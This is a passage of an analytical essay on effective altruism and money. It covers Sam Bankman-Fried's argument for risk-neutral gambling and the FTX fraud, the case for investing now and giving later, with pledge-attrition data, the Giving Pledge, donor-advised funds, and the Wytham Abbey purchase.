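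80,000 Hours illustrates his choice with a Google salary of $250,000 and a charity chief executive's salary of $65,000. On those figures, his neutral share would have been 74 per cent. By giving half, he would have kept $60,000 a year more than in the charity job and donated $125,000, enough to cover nearly two chief executives' salaries.

In 2022, Kaufman left Google for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. The couple still give a significant part of their income, but much less in total, and now expect to do most of their good through their work. Their record shows that a well-paid donor can keep giving for over a decade and then give up the high salary, but not how common this is, especially since 80,000 Hours used to feature Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, on the same web page as the couple.

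## Sam Bankman-Fried and the argument for taking extreme risks with money

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to earn money to donate, and came to argue that donors should take far bigger risks than other rich people. He founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth tens of billions of dollars on paper and said he would give almost all of it away. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud.

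### Why a donor might take bigger risks

Suppose Leah, the trader, has $1 million and can take a bet with an even chance of turning it into $2.5 million or $250,000. On average she would end up with $1.375 million, but if she plans to spend the money on herself, she may be risking her house for the chance to buy a bigger one.

Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, the bet is worth as much to Leah as a guaranteed √(2.5 × 0.25) million dollars, or about $790,000, so she should refuse it and keep her million.

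If she plans to spend it all on malaria nets, the second million will protect about as many children as the first. She should then take the bet, because she should care only about the average payoff. Economists call this being risk-neutral.

Bankman-Fried made this argument in an interview with Wiblin (2022), the head of research at 80,000 Hours. He said fighting a single tropical disease could use a billion dollars a year, and guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion in total before they risked running out of good things to fund. He completely agreed when Wiblin said it would be madness for most people to gamble $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

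He said he had started FTX on the same reasoning. He was the most optimistic person at Alameda about the idea, and even he gave it only a 20 per cent chance of success, but he thought it worth trying because a successful exchange could earn so much. There is nothing dishonest about this. People often invest in start-ups that will probably fail, knowing they may lose their money.

### Double or nothing

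In an interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen tested how far Bankman-Fried would take the idea (Cowen, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*). Cowen offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried asked whether the two Earths would interact and wondered how anyone could know the odds, but he accepted the bet as a hypothetical. Cowen objected that if he kept playing, he would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

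The same game with $1 billion goes like this:

| Rounds played | Average result | Chance of having anything left | Amount left if every round is won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.02 billion | 51% | $2 billion |
| 5 | $1.10 billion | 3.5% | $32 billion |
| 10 | $1.22 billion | 0.12% | $1,024 billion |

Each round multiplies the average by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent. But after ten rounds the player has only about a one in 840 chance of having any money left. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average, will always want another round, and someone who never stops is certain to lose everything.

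A defender can reply that nobody plays forever, and that ten rounds are better than none if every dollar does the same amount of good. This is true, but the whole gain depends on the tiny chance of having $1,024 billion, about ten times the amount at which Bankman-Fried thought donors might run out of good uses. If, as an extreme case, money beyond $100 billion did no good, ten rounds would be worth only $119 million on average, and the player should stop after six.

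The value of extra money may start to fall much earlier for a very large donor. If Leah loses her million, other donors can keep her favourite charity open. Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermists give priority to the distant future), so those projects couldn't easily have replaced him. If they could use his first $10 billion well and the next $10 billion only half as well, he would need a two-in-three chance of winning, rather than an even one, to justify Wiblin's gamble.

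The argument also depends on donors gambling with their own money. Suppose a trader secretly takes $1 billion from customers and makes a bet with an even chance of doubling it or losing it. If the bet wins, the trader returns the billion and keeps another. If it loses, the customers lose their savings. On average the trader gains $500 million and the customers lose $500 million, so the bet creates no wealth. It would also appeal to a completely selfish person, since the customers bear the losses.

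Even when the money is made honestly, risk neutrality can suit the person who believes in it, because it gives a founder a moral reason to keep building a bigger company, which also brings fame and influence. Bankman-Fried told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful, and maybe also among the least successful. If a thousand founders played ten rounds of Cowen's game, about one would be left, with 1,024 times the original fortune, and podcasters would probably interview only that founder.

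### What happened to the money

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill for lunch in 2012, according to Beck's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2026). He then worked at the trading firm Jane Street, planning to donate his earnings, and took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016.

The fullest recent account of the fraud is Judge Barrington Parker's appeal court opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). FTX told customers that it kept their money safe. Gary Wang, an FTX co-founder, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges into its code that let Alameda draw up to $65 billion from the exchange. Alameda used customers' deposits to repay its lenders, make investments, fund political campaigns and buy property. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay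 them.

Some of the sums come from Bankman-Fried and Beck, and others from prosecutors and the managers who took over FTX:

| Use of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations up to early 2022, by his own estimate | $50–100 million |
| Grants in 2022 by the Future Fund, FTX's main effective altruist fund | $160 million |
| Political donations before the 2022 elections, according to prosecutors | Over $100 million |
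| Property in the Bahamas, according to FTX's new managers | Over $240 million |
| Investment in the AI company Anthropic | $500 million |
| Payments and loans to Bankman-Fried, according to FTX's new managers | $2.2 billion |

These figures overlap because he used some of the loans for investments and donations, so they can't be added together, and not all of the $2.2 billion was spending on himself. His donations and the Future Fund's grants totalled between $210 million and $260 million, about as much as the company spent on property in the Bahamas. A donor who thought only about the average amount of good per dollar would have had trouble justifying the property.

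Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been in a relationship with Bankman-Fried, testified that he was a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right action is whichever produces the most wellbeing. She said he thought utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing didn't work, and that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence in return for cooperating, which is a reason for caution, but her account of his attitude to risk fits what he had told Cowen in public.

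Bankman-Fried testified that he had believed customers would get their money back, because Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion. Judge Lewis Kaplan told the jury that such a belief would be no excuse if he had meant to deceive customers and deprive them of their money, even temporarily. The guilty verdict therefore establishes that he deceived people on purpose, but not that he expected them to lose anything.

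Judge Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that Kaplan found he had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial, and put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reproduces a courtroom report in which Kaplan describes him as willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". Answers to thought experiments are usually poor evidence of how people behave, since philosophers often accept strange conclusions without acting on them, but Bankman-Fried had also praised large gambles when talking about real money.

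White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that some of FTX's investments, especially the one in Anthropic, later rose in value and helped repay customers. The appeal court held that this was irrelevant to whether Bankman-Fried had committed fraud. The gains don't justify the risk morally either, because the customers hadn't agreed to it.

The appeal court upheld the conviction and an $11.02 billion forfeiture order in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, and that a judge had refused him a new trial in April. He petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September, and EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for the government's response. He still says he is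 innocent.

### Four readings of his motives

The simplest explanation is that Bankman-Fried's ethics were a front. A few days after the bankruptcy, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether they had mostly been one. He said that was a lot of it, but not all. He later said he had been talking about companies' public relations, not his charitable aims. Either statement could have been an attempt to look better, so the messages are weak evidence of whether his ethics were sincere.

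His donations are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem, because giving away customers' money cost him little and made FTX more respectable. But he adopted these ideas as a student and took the pledge before he founded either company, so if he was pretending, he started years before he had a fortune to protect.

Another reading is that he was sincere but reckless, and thought using the deposits gave him a good enough chance of making a much larger fortune for charity. His interviews and Ellison's testimony support this. In a new book, *Stealing the Future*, the journalist David Morris goes further, arguing that effective altruism taught Bankman-Fried that the end justified the means. Beck thinks Morris's strongest evidence is Bankman-Fried's speech at his sentencing, where he spent 20 minutes insisting that FTX would have survived if nobody had leaked Alameda's balance sheet, though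 showing remorse might have served him better. Beck isn't persuaded that effective altruism was the main influence. An innocent man, or a guilty one planning an appeal, might also have given that speech.

The calculation would also have been very bad. It should have included the chance of getting caught, the harm to customers and the damage to every cause associated with him. In the interview with Wiblin, Bankman-Fried put the chance that he would give away less than $1 billion at under 10 per cent. FTX collapsed about nine months later. He admitted at his trial that it had never had a dedicated risk management team. Anyone seriously calculating risks with billions of dollars would have wanted one. MacAskill said in 2024 that he doubted there had been a careful calculation, partly because research on white-collar criminals suggests that they seldom make one. This view is convenient for MacAskill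 as a leader of the movement, but the lack of a risk team supports it.

He may also have had mixed motives, wanting to prevent pandemics while enjoying gambling, political influence and fame. Some people who have studied the case suggest that he felt unusually little empathy or guilt, and so could believe in helping humanity without feeling bad about the people he was deceiving. This is possible but speculative. Mixed motives fit the donations, the Bahamas property and the celebrity endorsements better than pure greed or pure altruism would, but they would fit almost any set of facts, which weakens the explanation.

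Finally, he might have deceived himself, though this can't explain all of the fraud. Ellison testified that he told her to send a lender a false balance sheet, which people don't usually do by mistake. Can Sun, FTX's former top lawyer, said that Bankman-Fried asked for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none of them. Someone who honestly believed he was entitled to the money would probably have been surprised.

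But he could have lied to customers while fooling himself about whether the lies would harm them. Much of Alameda's wealth was in cryptocurrencies connected to FTX, and their prices would collapse if the exchange got into trouble. Valued at their latest prices, they could seem more than enough to repay everyone, which he had good reason to want to believe. White quotes him still insisting in November 2025 that FTX had been solvent, apparently using his own definition of the word. By then the claim also helped his appeal, so repeating it doesn't show that he believed it.

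The best-supported view is that Bankman-Fried knowingly deceived people about their money and had mixed motives for doing so. He may also have told himself that it would all work out. Beck thinks he may have believed that effective altruism justified the fraud, or may have used it as "a convenient facade". In early 2026, Bankman-Fried was praising Donald Trump and explaining online why he had become a Republican. Beck takes this as a sign that Bankman-Fried changes his beliefs to suit his needs, but it's weak evidence of how he thought in 2021, since a prisoner who wants a pardon has good reason to flatter the president.

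### What his case says about other effective altruists

FTX shows that a pledge, a modest lifestyle and fluency in moral philosophy don't guarantee honesty, but one case can't show how often effective altruists are dishonest. That would require comparing them with similar people outside the movement, such as the founders of other cryptocurrency companies. Beck mentions Elizabeth Holmes, who wasn't an effective altruist but committed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos while apparently believing it would improve the world's health.

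Ellison and Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, also had ties to effective altruism, and both pleaded guilty. Because they worked for the same man at the same company, they don't count as separate tests of whether the philosophy leads to fraud. Singh testified that he had wanted to resign because he knew he was taking part in something "heinously criminal". People with similar beliefs reacted to Bankman-Fried in very different ways. In 2018, a group of Alameda's early employees, many of them effective altruists, had left after losing trust in him.

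The case is more informative about how the movement judged a rich donor. Wiblin told listeners he didn't doubt that Bankman-Fried would give his money away, because he couldn't see what would tempt him to keep it. Bankman-Fried had no interest in yachts or expensive cars, though he admitted to liking nice apartments. Wiblin overlooked influence and admiration, which can tempt people who have little interest in luxuries. Effective altruist organisations also had a financial interest in trusting Bankman-Fried. According to Beck, the Future Fund, which MacAskill helped to lead, gave $33 million to groups connected to MacAskill. This was a conflict of interest because the money could have affected MacAskill's judgement, but it isn't evidence that it did or that he knew about the fraud.

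The movement's leaders condemned Bankman-Fried quickly. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy or shortly before. MacAskill said he was furious and ashamed to have been taken in, and pointed to earlier effective altruist writing against breaking ordinary moral rules for a good end. 80,000 Hours put a notice on the interview saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

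None of this answers the argument about risk, since a donor could accept all of it and still bet their own last dollar on a 51 per cent chance of winning. The notes to the interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (Wiblin, 2022) now direct listeners to clarifications of Bankman-Fried's views on diminishing returns and risk aversion, which determine whether the $10 billion gamble makes sense.

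## The argument for investing now and giving later

A donor who dislikes gambling can still hope to give more by waiting. If Nina invests her $50,000 bonus and earns 5 per cent a year above inflation, she will have about $81,000 to give in ten years. Supporters call this patient philanthropy. Waiting also lets her keep the money in the meantime, so she has a selfish reason to prefer it.

### The case for waiting

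The gains become very large over long periods. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5 per cent a year, which would be worth over $125,000 after one century and about $17 million after two centuries.

In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, the economist Philip Trammell (2018) compares the interest a donor can earn with the rate at which doing a given amount of good becomes more expensive. If the interest rate is higher, donors who don't expect to learn anything useful should wait. RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, or how much people prefer to have something sooner just because it is sooner. Impatient people will pay interest to avoid waiting, so a donor who doesn't mind waiting can profit from lending to them.

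*A simple case for patient philanthropy* uses a simple model to show why doing good gets more expensive. It assumes, as in Leah's bet, that each doubling of a person's spending is equally valuable, so an extra $10 does about half as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $500. If poor people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year, $10 does about 2 per cent less good each year. Nina's investments grow by 5 per cent a year, which more than makes up for this, so on these figures she should wait.

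Trammell thought learning mattered far more than interest, because nobody has a good way to predict the long-run effects of a donation. If Nina finds a charity in ten years that does three times as much good as her current favourite, the discovery will be worth more than all her investment returns. But if every donor waits for better evidence, nobody will pay for the research that produces it.

The best time to give also depends on other funders. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, considers a donor who shares a cause with less patient funders, and whose timing may affect when those funders spend. If governments are already paying for this year's malaria nets, for example, Nina could save her money for a year when they cut their budgets. But they might cut their budgets sooner if they knew she was saving.

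### The case for giving now

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor giving $10 billion to poor people today. The recipients could invest it themselves, and at 7 per cent a year it would grow to about $8.7 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it on food or a new roof, that is some evidence that the money is worth more to them now. This is a good objection to delaying a gift for the recipients' own benefit. It's weaker against a donor who wants to help people in 2126, since today's recipients have no particular reason to save for those people.

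Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, argues that a charity can invest a donation itself if it expects to use the money better later. That works if the charity is patient and Nina already knows which one she wants to support. If she doesn't know yet, she has a better reason to wait.

Some opportunities to give run out. Donors and governments tend to pay for the cheapest ways of saving lives first, and some problems, such as smallpox, have already been solved. Urgency is a less straightforward reason to give now, because for someone who counts everybody equally, a child's death this year is no worse than one in 2036. But delay can make some problems worse, such as an outbreak that has infected ten people this week and will have infected a thousand by next month.

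People who think dangerous AI is coming soon have a deadline for giving. Suppose Nina wants to fund AI safety research and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it will become too late to help. After ten years, her $81,000 would have only a 35 per cent chance of being useful, so it would be worth about $28,000 on average. But expecting dangerous AI soon can also be a reason to wait, because rapid progress might make AI shares far more valuable. That reason applies to Anthropic employees who intend to donate from shares they haven't sold.

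### What waiting is worth

All of this assumes that Nina eventually gives the money away. She might not, because of value drift, a change in a person's values or motivation over time that leads them to give less than they once intended. She might also lose the money in a divorce or die without a will. A simple formula includes these possibilities:

- *r* = the yearly return on the investment, after inflation
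- *d* = the yearly decline in how much good a dollar does
- *h* = the yearly chance that the money stops being available for charity, so that she never gives it
- *T* = the number of years she waits
- *Value of waiting* = [(1 + *r*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)]^*T*

The result is the value of investing one dollar, compared with giving it today. Anything above 1 favours waiting. With a return of 5 per cent, a decline of 2 per cent and a wait of 20 years, it depends heavily on *h*:

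| *h* | Chance that she gives the money | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 |
| 1% | 82% | 1.45 |
| 3% | 54% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.22 |

Waiting is better than giving now only if *h* is below about 2.8 per cent. The return and the decline together multiply the value of her money by 1.05 × 0.98, or 1.029, each year, and a higher *h* more than cancels that gain. A longer wait increases the expected gain or loss but doesn't change the threshold.

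The result also depends on *d*. Giving What We Can discounts future donations by 3.5 per cent a year, following British government guidance. If Nina used that figure, waiting would be better only if *h* was below 1.3 per cent. If *d* was 5 per cent, she would do slightly better to give now even if she was certain to keep her promise.

A long wait could still be worthwhile if she learns enough to find a better charity. She should then multiply the result by how many times as good that charity is. With *h* at 10 per cent over 20 years, the new charity would have to be 4.6 times as good to make up for the wait. That is possible, given how much charities differ, but she shouldn't assume she will find one.

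Someone who wants to keep the money can adjust any of these numbers, but *h* is probably the easiest. Nina can look up investment returns and some of the charities' costs, but not the chance that she will become less generous. If she feels committed today, even 1 per cent a year may seem pessimistic. But if she assumes 1 per cent and the true figure is 5 per cent, she will expect waiting to do 45 per cent more good when it will do 36 per cent less. Nine months before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried was also confident about his own future giving.

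### How long pledgers keep giving

A better starting point than Nina's feelings is what happened to other people who made similar promises. Whitfield studied people who took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge between 2013 and 2023, and fitted a curve to the share who recorded any donation each year:

| Time since pledging | Share recording a donation |
|---|---|
| First year | 59% |
| One year later | 44% |
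| Two years later | 36% |
| Five years later | 29% |
| Ten years later | 28% |

The curve counts anyone who recorded no gifts in a year as not giving that year. Whitfield then raises the estimate of total donations by 14 per cent to allow for gifts that people didn't record.

The share recording a donation falls by just over half in ten years, equivalent to losing 7.3 per cent of the remaining donors each year. If it then stays level for another ten years, the average loss over the twenty years is 3.7 per cent a year. Both rates exceed the 2.8 per cent at which waiting stops being worthwhile, even though they leave out everyone who recorded nothing in the first year.

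Pledgers don't have to report their donations, though. In a comment on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one said they had kept the pledge for ten years but reported barely any of their donations. When Giving What We Can surveyed people with no recorded donations in 2023, 28 of the 48 who answered said they had given to highly effective charities. But only about one in ten replied, and people who had kept their pledge were probably more willing to answer.

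The charity therefore followed up with 50 of those who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure, and all six said zero. Two others said they had given something but didn't say how much. From the two surveys, Whitfield estimates that only about 40 per cent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Six people is a very small sample, but their answers do suggest that most of the missing donations were never made.

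In an EA Forum discussion of the evaluation, one reader objected that Giving What We Can's membership figures could mislead people into thinking nearly all pledgers were still giving. Whitfield replied that the charity was only stating how many people had pledged. The figures are accurate, but anyone who used them to estimate their own chances of keeping a promise would be much too optimistic.

Even so, someone who goes a year without donating hasn't necessarily stopped for good. Most people who answered the follow-up survey said they intended to give in future or lacked the income to give in 2023. The true *h* may therefore be lower than the fall in recorded donations suggests. But some records may overstate donations. Until recently, when pledgers entered a regular donation, the website kept counting it until they ended the entry.

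*EA Survey 2018 Series*, an earlier survey, also found people failing to keep the pledge. It relied on people who still identified as members and were willing to fill in a survey about effective altruism, so it probably missed many who had left. It suggested that people gradually dropped out, but found no link between when they had pledged and whether they were keeping the pledge. That would make more sense if most dropouts left in the first few years, as in Whitfield's curve, than if people dropped out steadily.

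The 2018 survey also found that people earning over $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than people earning under $30,000. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers who stay give more over time, although it also reported the faster drop-out mentioned earlier. Both findings are encouraging for someone with a $50,000 bonus. Because the formula is based on the amount donated, a charity that lost half its donors could lose much less than half of its donations.

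None of these studies tested Nina's plan directly. They followed people who give from their income every year, whereas she would have to hand over $81,000 at once after ten years of getting used to owning it. She would need to decide only once, which might help, but she would have had no practice.

The early dropouts also suggest that waiting makes more sense for experienced donors. On Whitfield's curve, the number of donors falls by only about 4 per cent after the fifth year. If that continued, someone who had given for five years could invest a windfall for 15 more and still have a good chance of giving it away. A new pledger would do better to give now. But the data cover only about ten years, and experienced donors may be reliable because they give every year, so they might become less reliable if they stopped giving in order to invest.

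### Billionaires who promised half

The Giving Pledge is a longer test with much larger sums. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. It asks very rich people to promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills, but the promise isn't legally binding. Most signatories aren't known as effective altruists, but they face the same temptation to put off giving.

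In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) examined the pledge's American signatories, counting each couple or family as one. Of the 57 who signed in 2010, 32 were alive and still billionaires. These 32 had given away 17.8 per cent of their wealth on average, and only Laura and John Arnold had given away half. The report also covered 22 signatories from any year who had died. Eight of them had given away at least half, and the average was 43 per cent.

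The study's method makes people who gave early look less generous, because it divides what someone has given by the sum of those gifts and their current wealth. Suppose a man with $2 billion gave away half of it in 2010, and the rest grew by 283 per cent, as the 32 billionaires' combined wealth did. He would have given $1 billion and would now have $3.83 billion, so by the study's measure he would have given away only 21 per cent.

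The living signatories haven't broken their promise, because they can still leave the money in their wills. Those who have died are a better test, but their results can't be converted into a yearly *h*. Someone who left 45 per cent to charity failed the pledge but gave most of what they had promised. Some estates are also unsettled, and the study's counts of those who did and didn't fulfil the pledge add up to 21 instead of 22.

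Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their data are incomplete and may omit anonymous gifts and donations through private companies. But they counted gifts to the signatories' own foundations whether or not the foundations had spent the money. About 80 per cent of the $206 billion that the 2010 signatories had given went to foundations, so working charities may have received much less than that total.

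Lutz (2025) reports in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* that the Giving Pledge called the study misleading. It fairly criticised the incomplete data but wrongly said the study had left out gifts to foundations, since the Arnolds passed the halfway mark mainly by giving to their own foundation.

Angelo (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* that Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's interim lead, has since said that many signatories have already met their commitments. The organisation doesn't track who has given what, so the claim is difficult to check. Buffett has given more than $60 billion, but wrote that his early plans for philanthropy "did not prove feasible". Lake (2026) reports in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* that French Gates said no when an interviewer asked her whether the signatories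 had given enough.

Many signatories have fallen behind partly because they are getting richer so quickly. MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, has given away $26 billion, and her fortune is still growing. The combined wealth of the 32 who are still billionaires grew by about 6.7 per cent a year after inflation, even after their donations, though this figure leaves out signatories whose fortunes had fallen below $1 billion. At that return, waiting would be worthwhile as long as *h* was below 4.4 per cent. These people have far more to donate because they waited, but charities benefit only if they donate it.

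Signatories can also change their minds. Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* reports that Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase withdrew in 2024, and that Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, amended his pledge so that he could support for-profit projects. They may have had good reasons, but anyone who plans to give later should allow for the chance of changing their mind too.

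### What a donor-advised fund changes

Nina could also wait without keeping the money, by irrevocably giving the $50,000 to a charitable account called a donor-advised fund. She can advise later on when and where to grant it. She can usually claim a tax deduction straight away, and the money can stay invested.

Almost every argument for investing now and giving later applies equally to money in an account reserved for charity. The donor's money can grow at about the same rate, minus fees, and she can spend ten years learning about charities. The main thing she gives up is the chance to spend the money on herself. If she would still rather keep it in her own name, she needs another reason. She may have a good one, such as wanting savings in case she loses her job, but it would be for her own benefit rather than that of malaria patients.

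The fund stops her from taking the money back but doesn't ensure that it reaches a charity that runs programmes. If the account grows by 5 per cent a year and she grants only the growth, it will never run out. After 20 years she will have granted $50,000, and the account will still hold $50,000. If she grants nothing in that time, it will hold about $133,000, none of which will have paid for nets.

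She could also lose interest in malaria and give the money to an opera house. It would still go to charity, but not to the people she had waited to help. Giving What We Can leaves donor-advised funds out of its estimate of the share of pledgers' donations that goes to effective charities, because it can't tell which charities will eventually get the money. Outsiders also have trouble tracing gifts to these funds, because the funds don't have to name their donors. Collins and colleagues found only $5 billion in such gifts from the 2010 signatories, and think the true figure is higher for this reason.

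Private foundations can also hold money for a long time. American law requires them to pay out at least 5 per cent a year. Foundations set up by the living 2010 signatories paid out a median of 9.2 per cent in 2023, but together still held $120 billion. To keep his gifts to the Gates Foundation from accumulating, Buffett required it to spend the full amount of each year's gift in the following year, on top of the legal minimum.

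## The argument for spending on oneself in order to do more good

Effective altruists can also find moral reasons to spend money on themselves. If hiring a cleaner for $30 an hour frees somebody to do charity work worth $100 an hour, the charity benefits, and the worker also avoids a chore. On this view, pay, comfort and spare time are means of doing more good. Businesses buy their staff better chairs for the same reason, but they can often tell from their accounts whether the spending paid off. It is much harder to tell whether such spending helps someone who is trying to prevent the next pandemic.

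### A $50 taxi

Suppose Martin works for a pandemic-prevention charity and can get home by bus or by a taxi that costs $50 more and saves an hour. The charity values an extra hour of his work at $100, meaning that it would be equally happy with a $100 donation. If *p* is the share of the saved hour that he spends working, the taxi gains $100 × *p* − $50. It pays only if he works for more than half of the hour. Over 200 journeys, costing $10,000, the result looks like this:

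| Share of saved time worked | Extra hours of work | Value of the work | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | $20,000 | $10,000 gain |
| 50% | 100 | $10,000 | None |
| 30% | 60 | $6,000 | $4,000 loss |

Few people measure *p*. Martin could toss a coin each day to choose between bus and taxi, and write down how many hours he worked. Without a record, he'll probably find it easier to remember the evening when he got home early and finished a report than the evenings when he had a long bath.

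The $100 may also be too high, since an extra hour at the end of a long day is probably worth less than an average one. And if he usually gets 20 minutes of useful reading done on the bus but none in the taxi, he has to work for 50 minutes of the saved hour to break even.

In the bottom row of the table, Martin also gets 140 hours of free time. He might happily pay $4,000 for that, or about $29 an hour, but he would be buying leisure, and the money shouldn't come out of his donations.

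### The free-spending debate of 2022

For years, effective altruists had little money to spend on comfort. In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism worked from a poorly lit room in the basement of an Oxford estate agent, where about a dozen people ate baguettes and hummus for lunch every day. Starting salaries were £15,000, and MacAskill had lent the organisation his life savings of £7,000. By early 2022, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had promised billions. Student groups were offering free restaurant dinners, and organisers could fly across the Atlantic to conferences for free.

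Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile but worried about its side effects, including damage to the movement's reputation. He had recently spent more time answering objections about spending, some from committed members, than answering the usual objections to effective altruism. At his benchmark of $5,000 per life saved, a $10,000 venue for a student retreat costs as much as saving two people.

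Rosenfeld also worried about biased judgement. A first-year student who starts a group devoted to the distant future might get pay, flights and free books, and he asked how hard that student would look for flaws in the philosophy. He had met several organisers who weren't convinced by it but did the work for the money. He had also heard people talk, perhaps as a joke, about pretending to be effective altruists to get a free trip.

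Another effective altruist thought the biggest danger was people who came only for the money. Honest managers sometimes put their organisation ahead of their own careers, so managers who never do will tend to get promoted over them. They can then hide bad news and hire people like themselves, until hardly anyone honest is left. The evidence that this was happening in effective altruism was thin, mostly second-hand remarks about how easy it was to get free things. Sceptics replied that funders wanted to see results before they paid again. The Future Fund also rejected over 95 per cent of applicants in its open call, though that doesn't show it rejected the right ones.

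A retreat that looks terrible in a newspaper can still produce several good researchers, so a bad reputation isn't evidence of waste. Bias is also different from opportunism. Asking applicants whether they believe in the cause might identify some opportunists, but not a sincere student who believes in it partly because of the free flights.

MacAskill replied that the movement could also fail by being too timid. He thought frugality mattered less now that more money was available, and that people should buy time and productivity when they could. He asked whether effective altruists might be fooling themselves about this, and recommended avoiding needless luxury. He also pointed out that living on rice and beans is a useful signal that someone really cares, because it is easier for people who do. He praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Toyota Corolla, but that turned out to be a very poor signal.

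Some people saw frugality as a bad sign. One commenter was put off by the movement's early reluctance to pay for retreats that seemed good value, and suspected that members were doing what they thought an altruist should do instead of working out what would help.

### Wytham Abbey

The best-known purchase of the period was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford dating from 1480. Effective Ventures, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it in April 2022 for just under £15 million. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it as a conference venue, and none of the money came from FTX.

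Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the project, had been impressed by specialist conference centres such as Oberwolfach, where mathematicians can spend a week on ideas without having to organise meals. He expected the abbey to cost about the same as renting venues, or slightly less, and to make many more workshops possible. He had visited two cheaper country houses, at about £6 million and £9 million, but they needed building work that could have cost millions and taken years. He admitted he was a little nervous about how the purchase would look, but thought people should do what was good even if it looked bad.

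Critics thought the purchase looked bad for good reason. One pointed out that Cotton-Barratt's explanation would have read almost the same if the house had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. A supporter argued that beautiful old buildings make people think more seriously and creatively, though the effect is hard to quantify. Another reader called this motivated reasoning. Beauty may well help, but an unmeasured benefit can be used to justify almost any price. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* suggests that the sudden abundance of money probably led people to check some decisions less carefully.

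Claire Zabel assessed the grant of over £10 million for Open Philanthropy while sitting on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity receiving it. One critic was astonished that she could do both. A defender replied that she gained nothing personally and that a large funder benefits from having someone on the charity's board. Both points are fair, but a colleague could have assessed the grant instead.

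Zabel explained that Open Philanthropy had treated the real cost as a few million pounds or dollars, because Effective Ventures could always sell the house and seemed unlikely to lose most of the investment. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) confirms that it sold for £5.95 million, about 60 per cent less than it had cost. The charity completed the sale in November 2025, after cutting the asking price because the market for country estates was weak. At $5,000 per life, the £9 million difference would have saved roughly 2,400 people, though Open Philanthropy might well have spent it on something else.

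The sale followed an evaluation by Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy. He counted the money saved on other venues, the extra events the abbey made possible and any improvement in the quality of events. These benefits would comfortably have justified the running costs by the standard Open Philanthropy used before FTX collapsed, but not by the stricter one it adopted afterwards. He said reputation was among his ten most important considerations but not among the top three.

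In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, regretted not objecting to the grant. He said he had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and self-interest, harming people who had nothing to do with it. Others in the movement complained that selling a useful building to protect the movement's image was the real betrayal of effective altruist principles.

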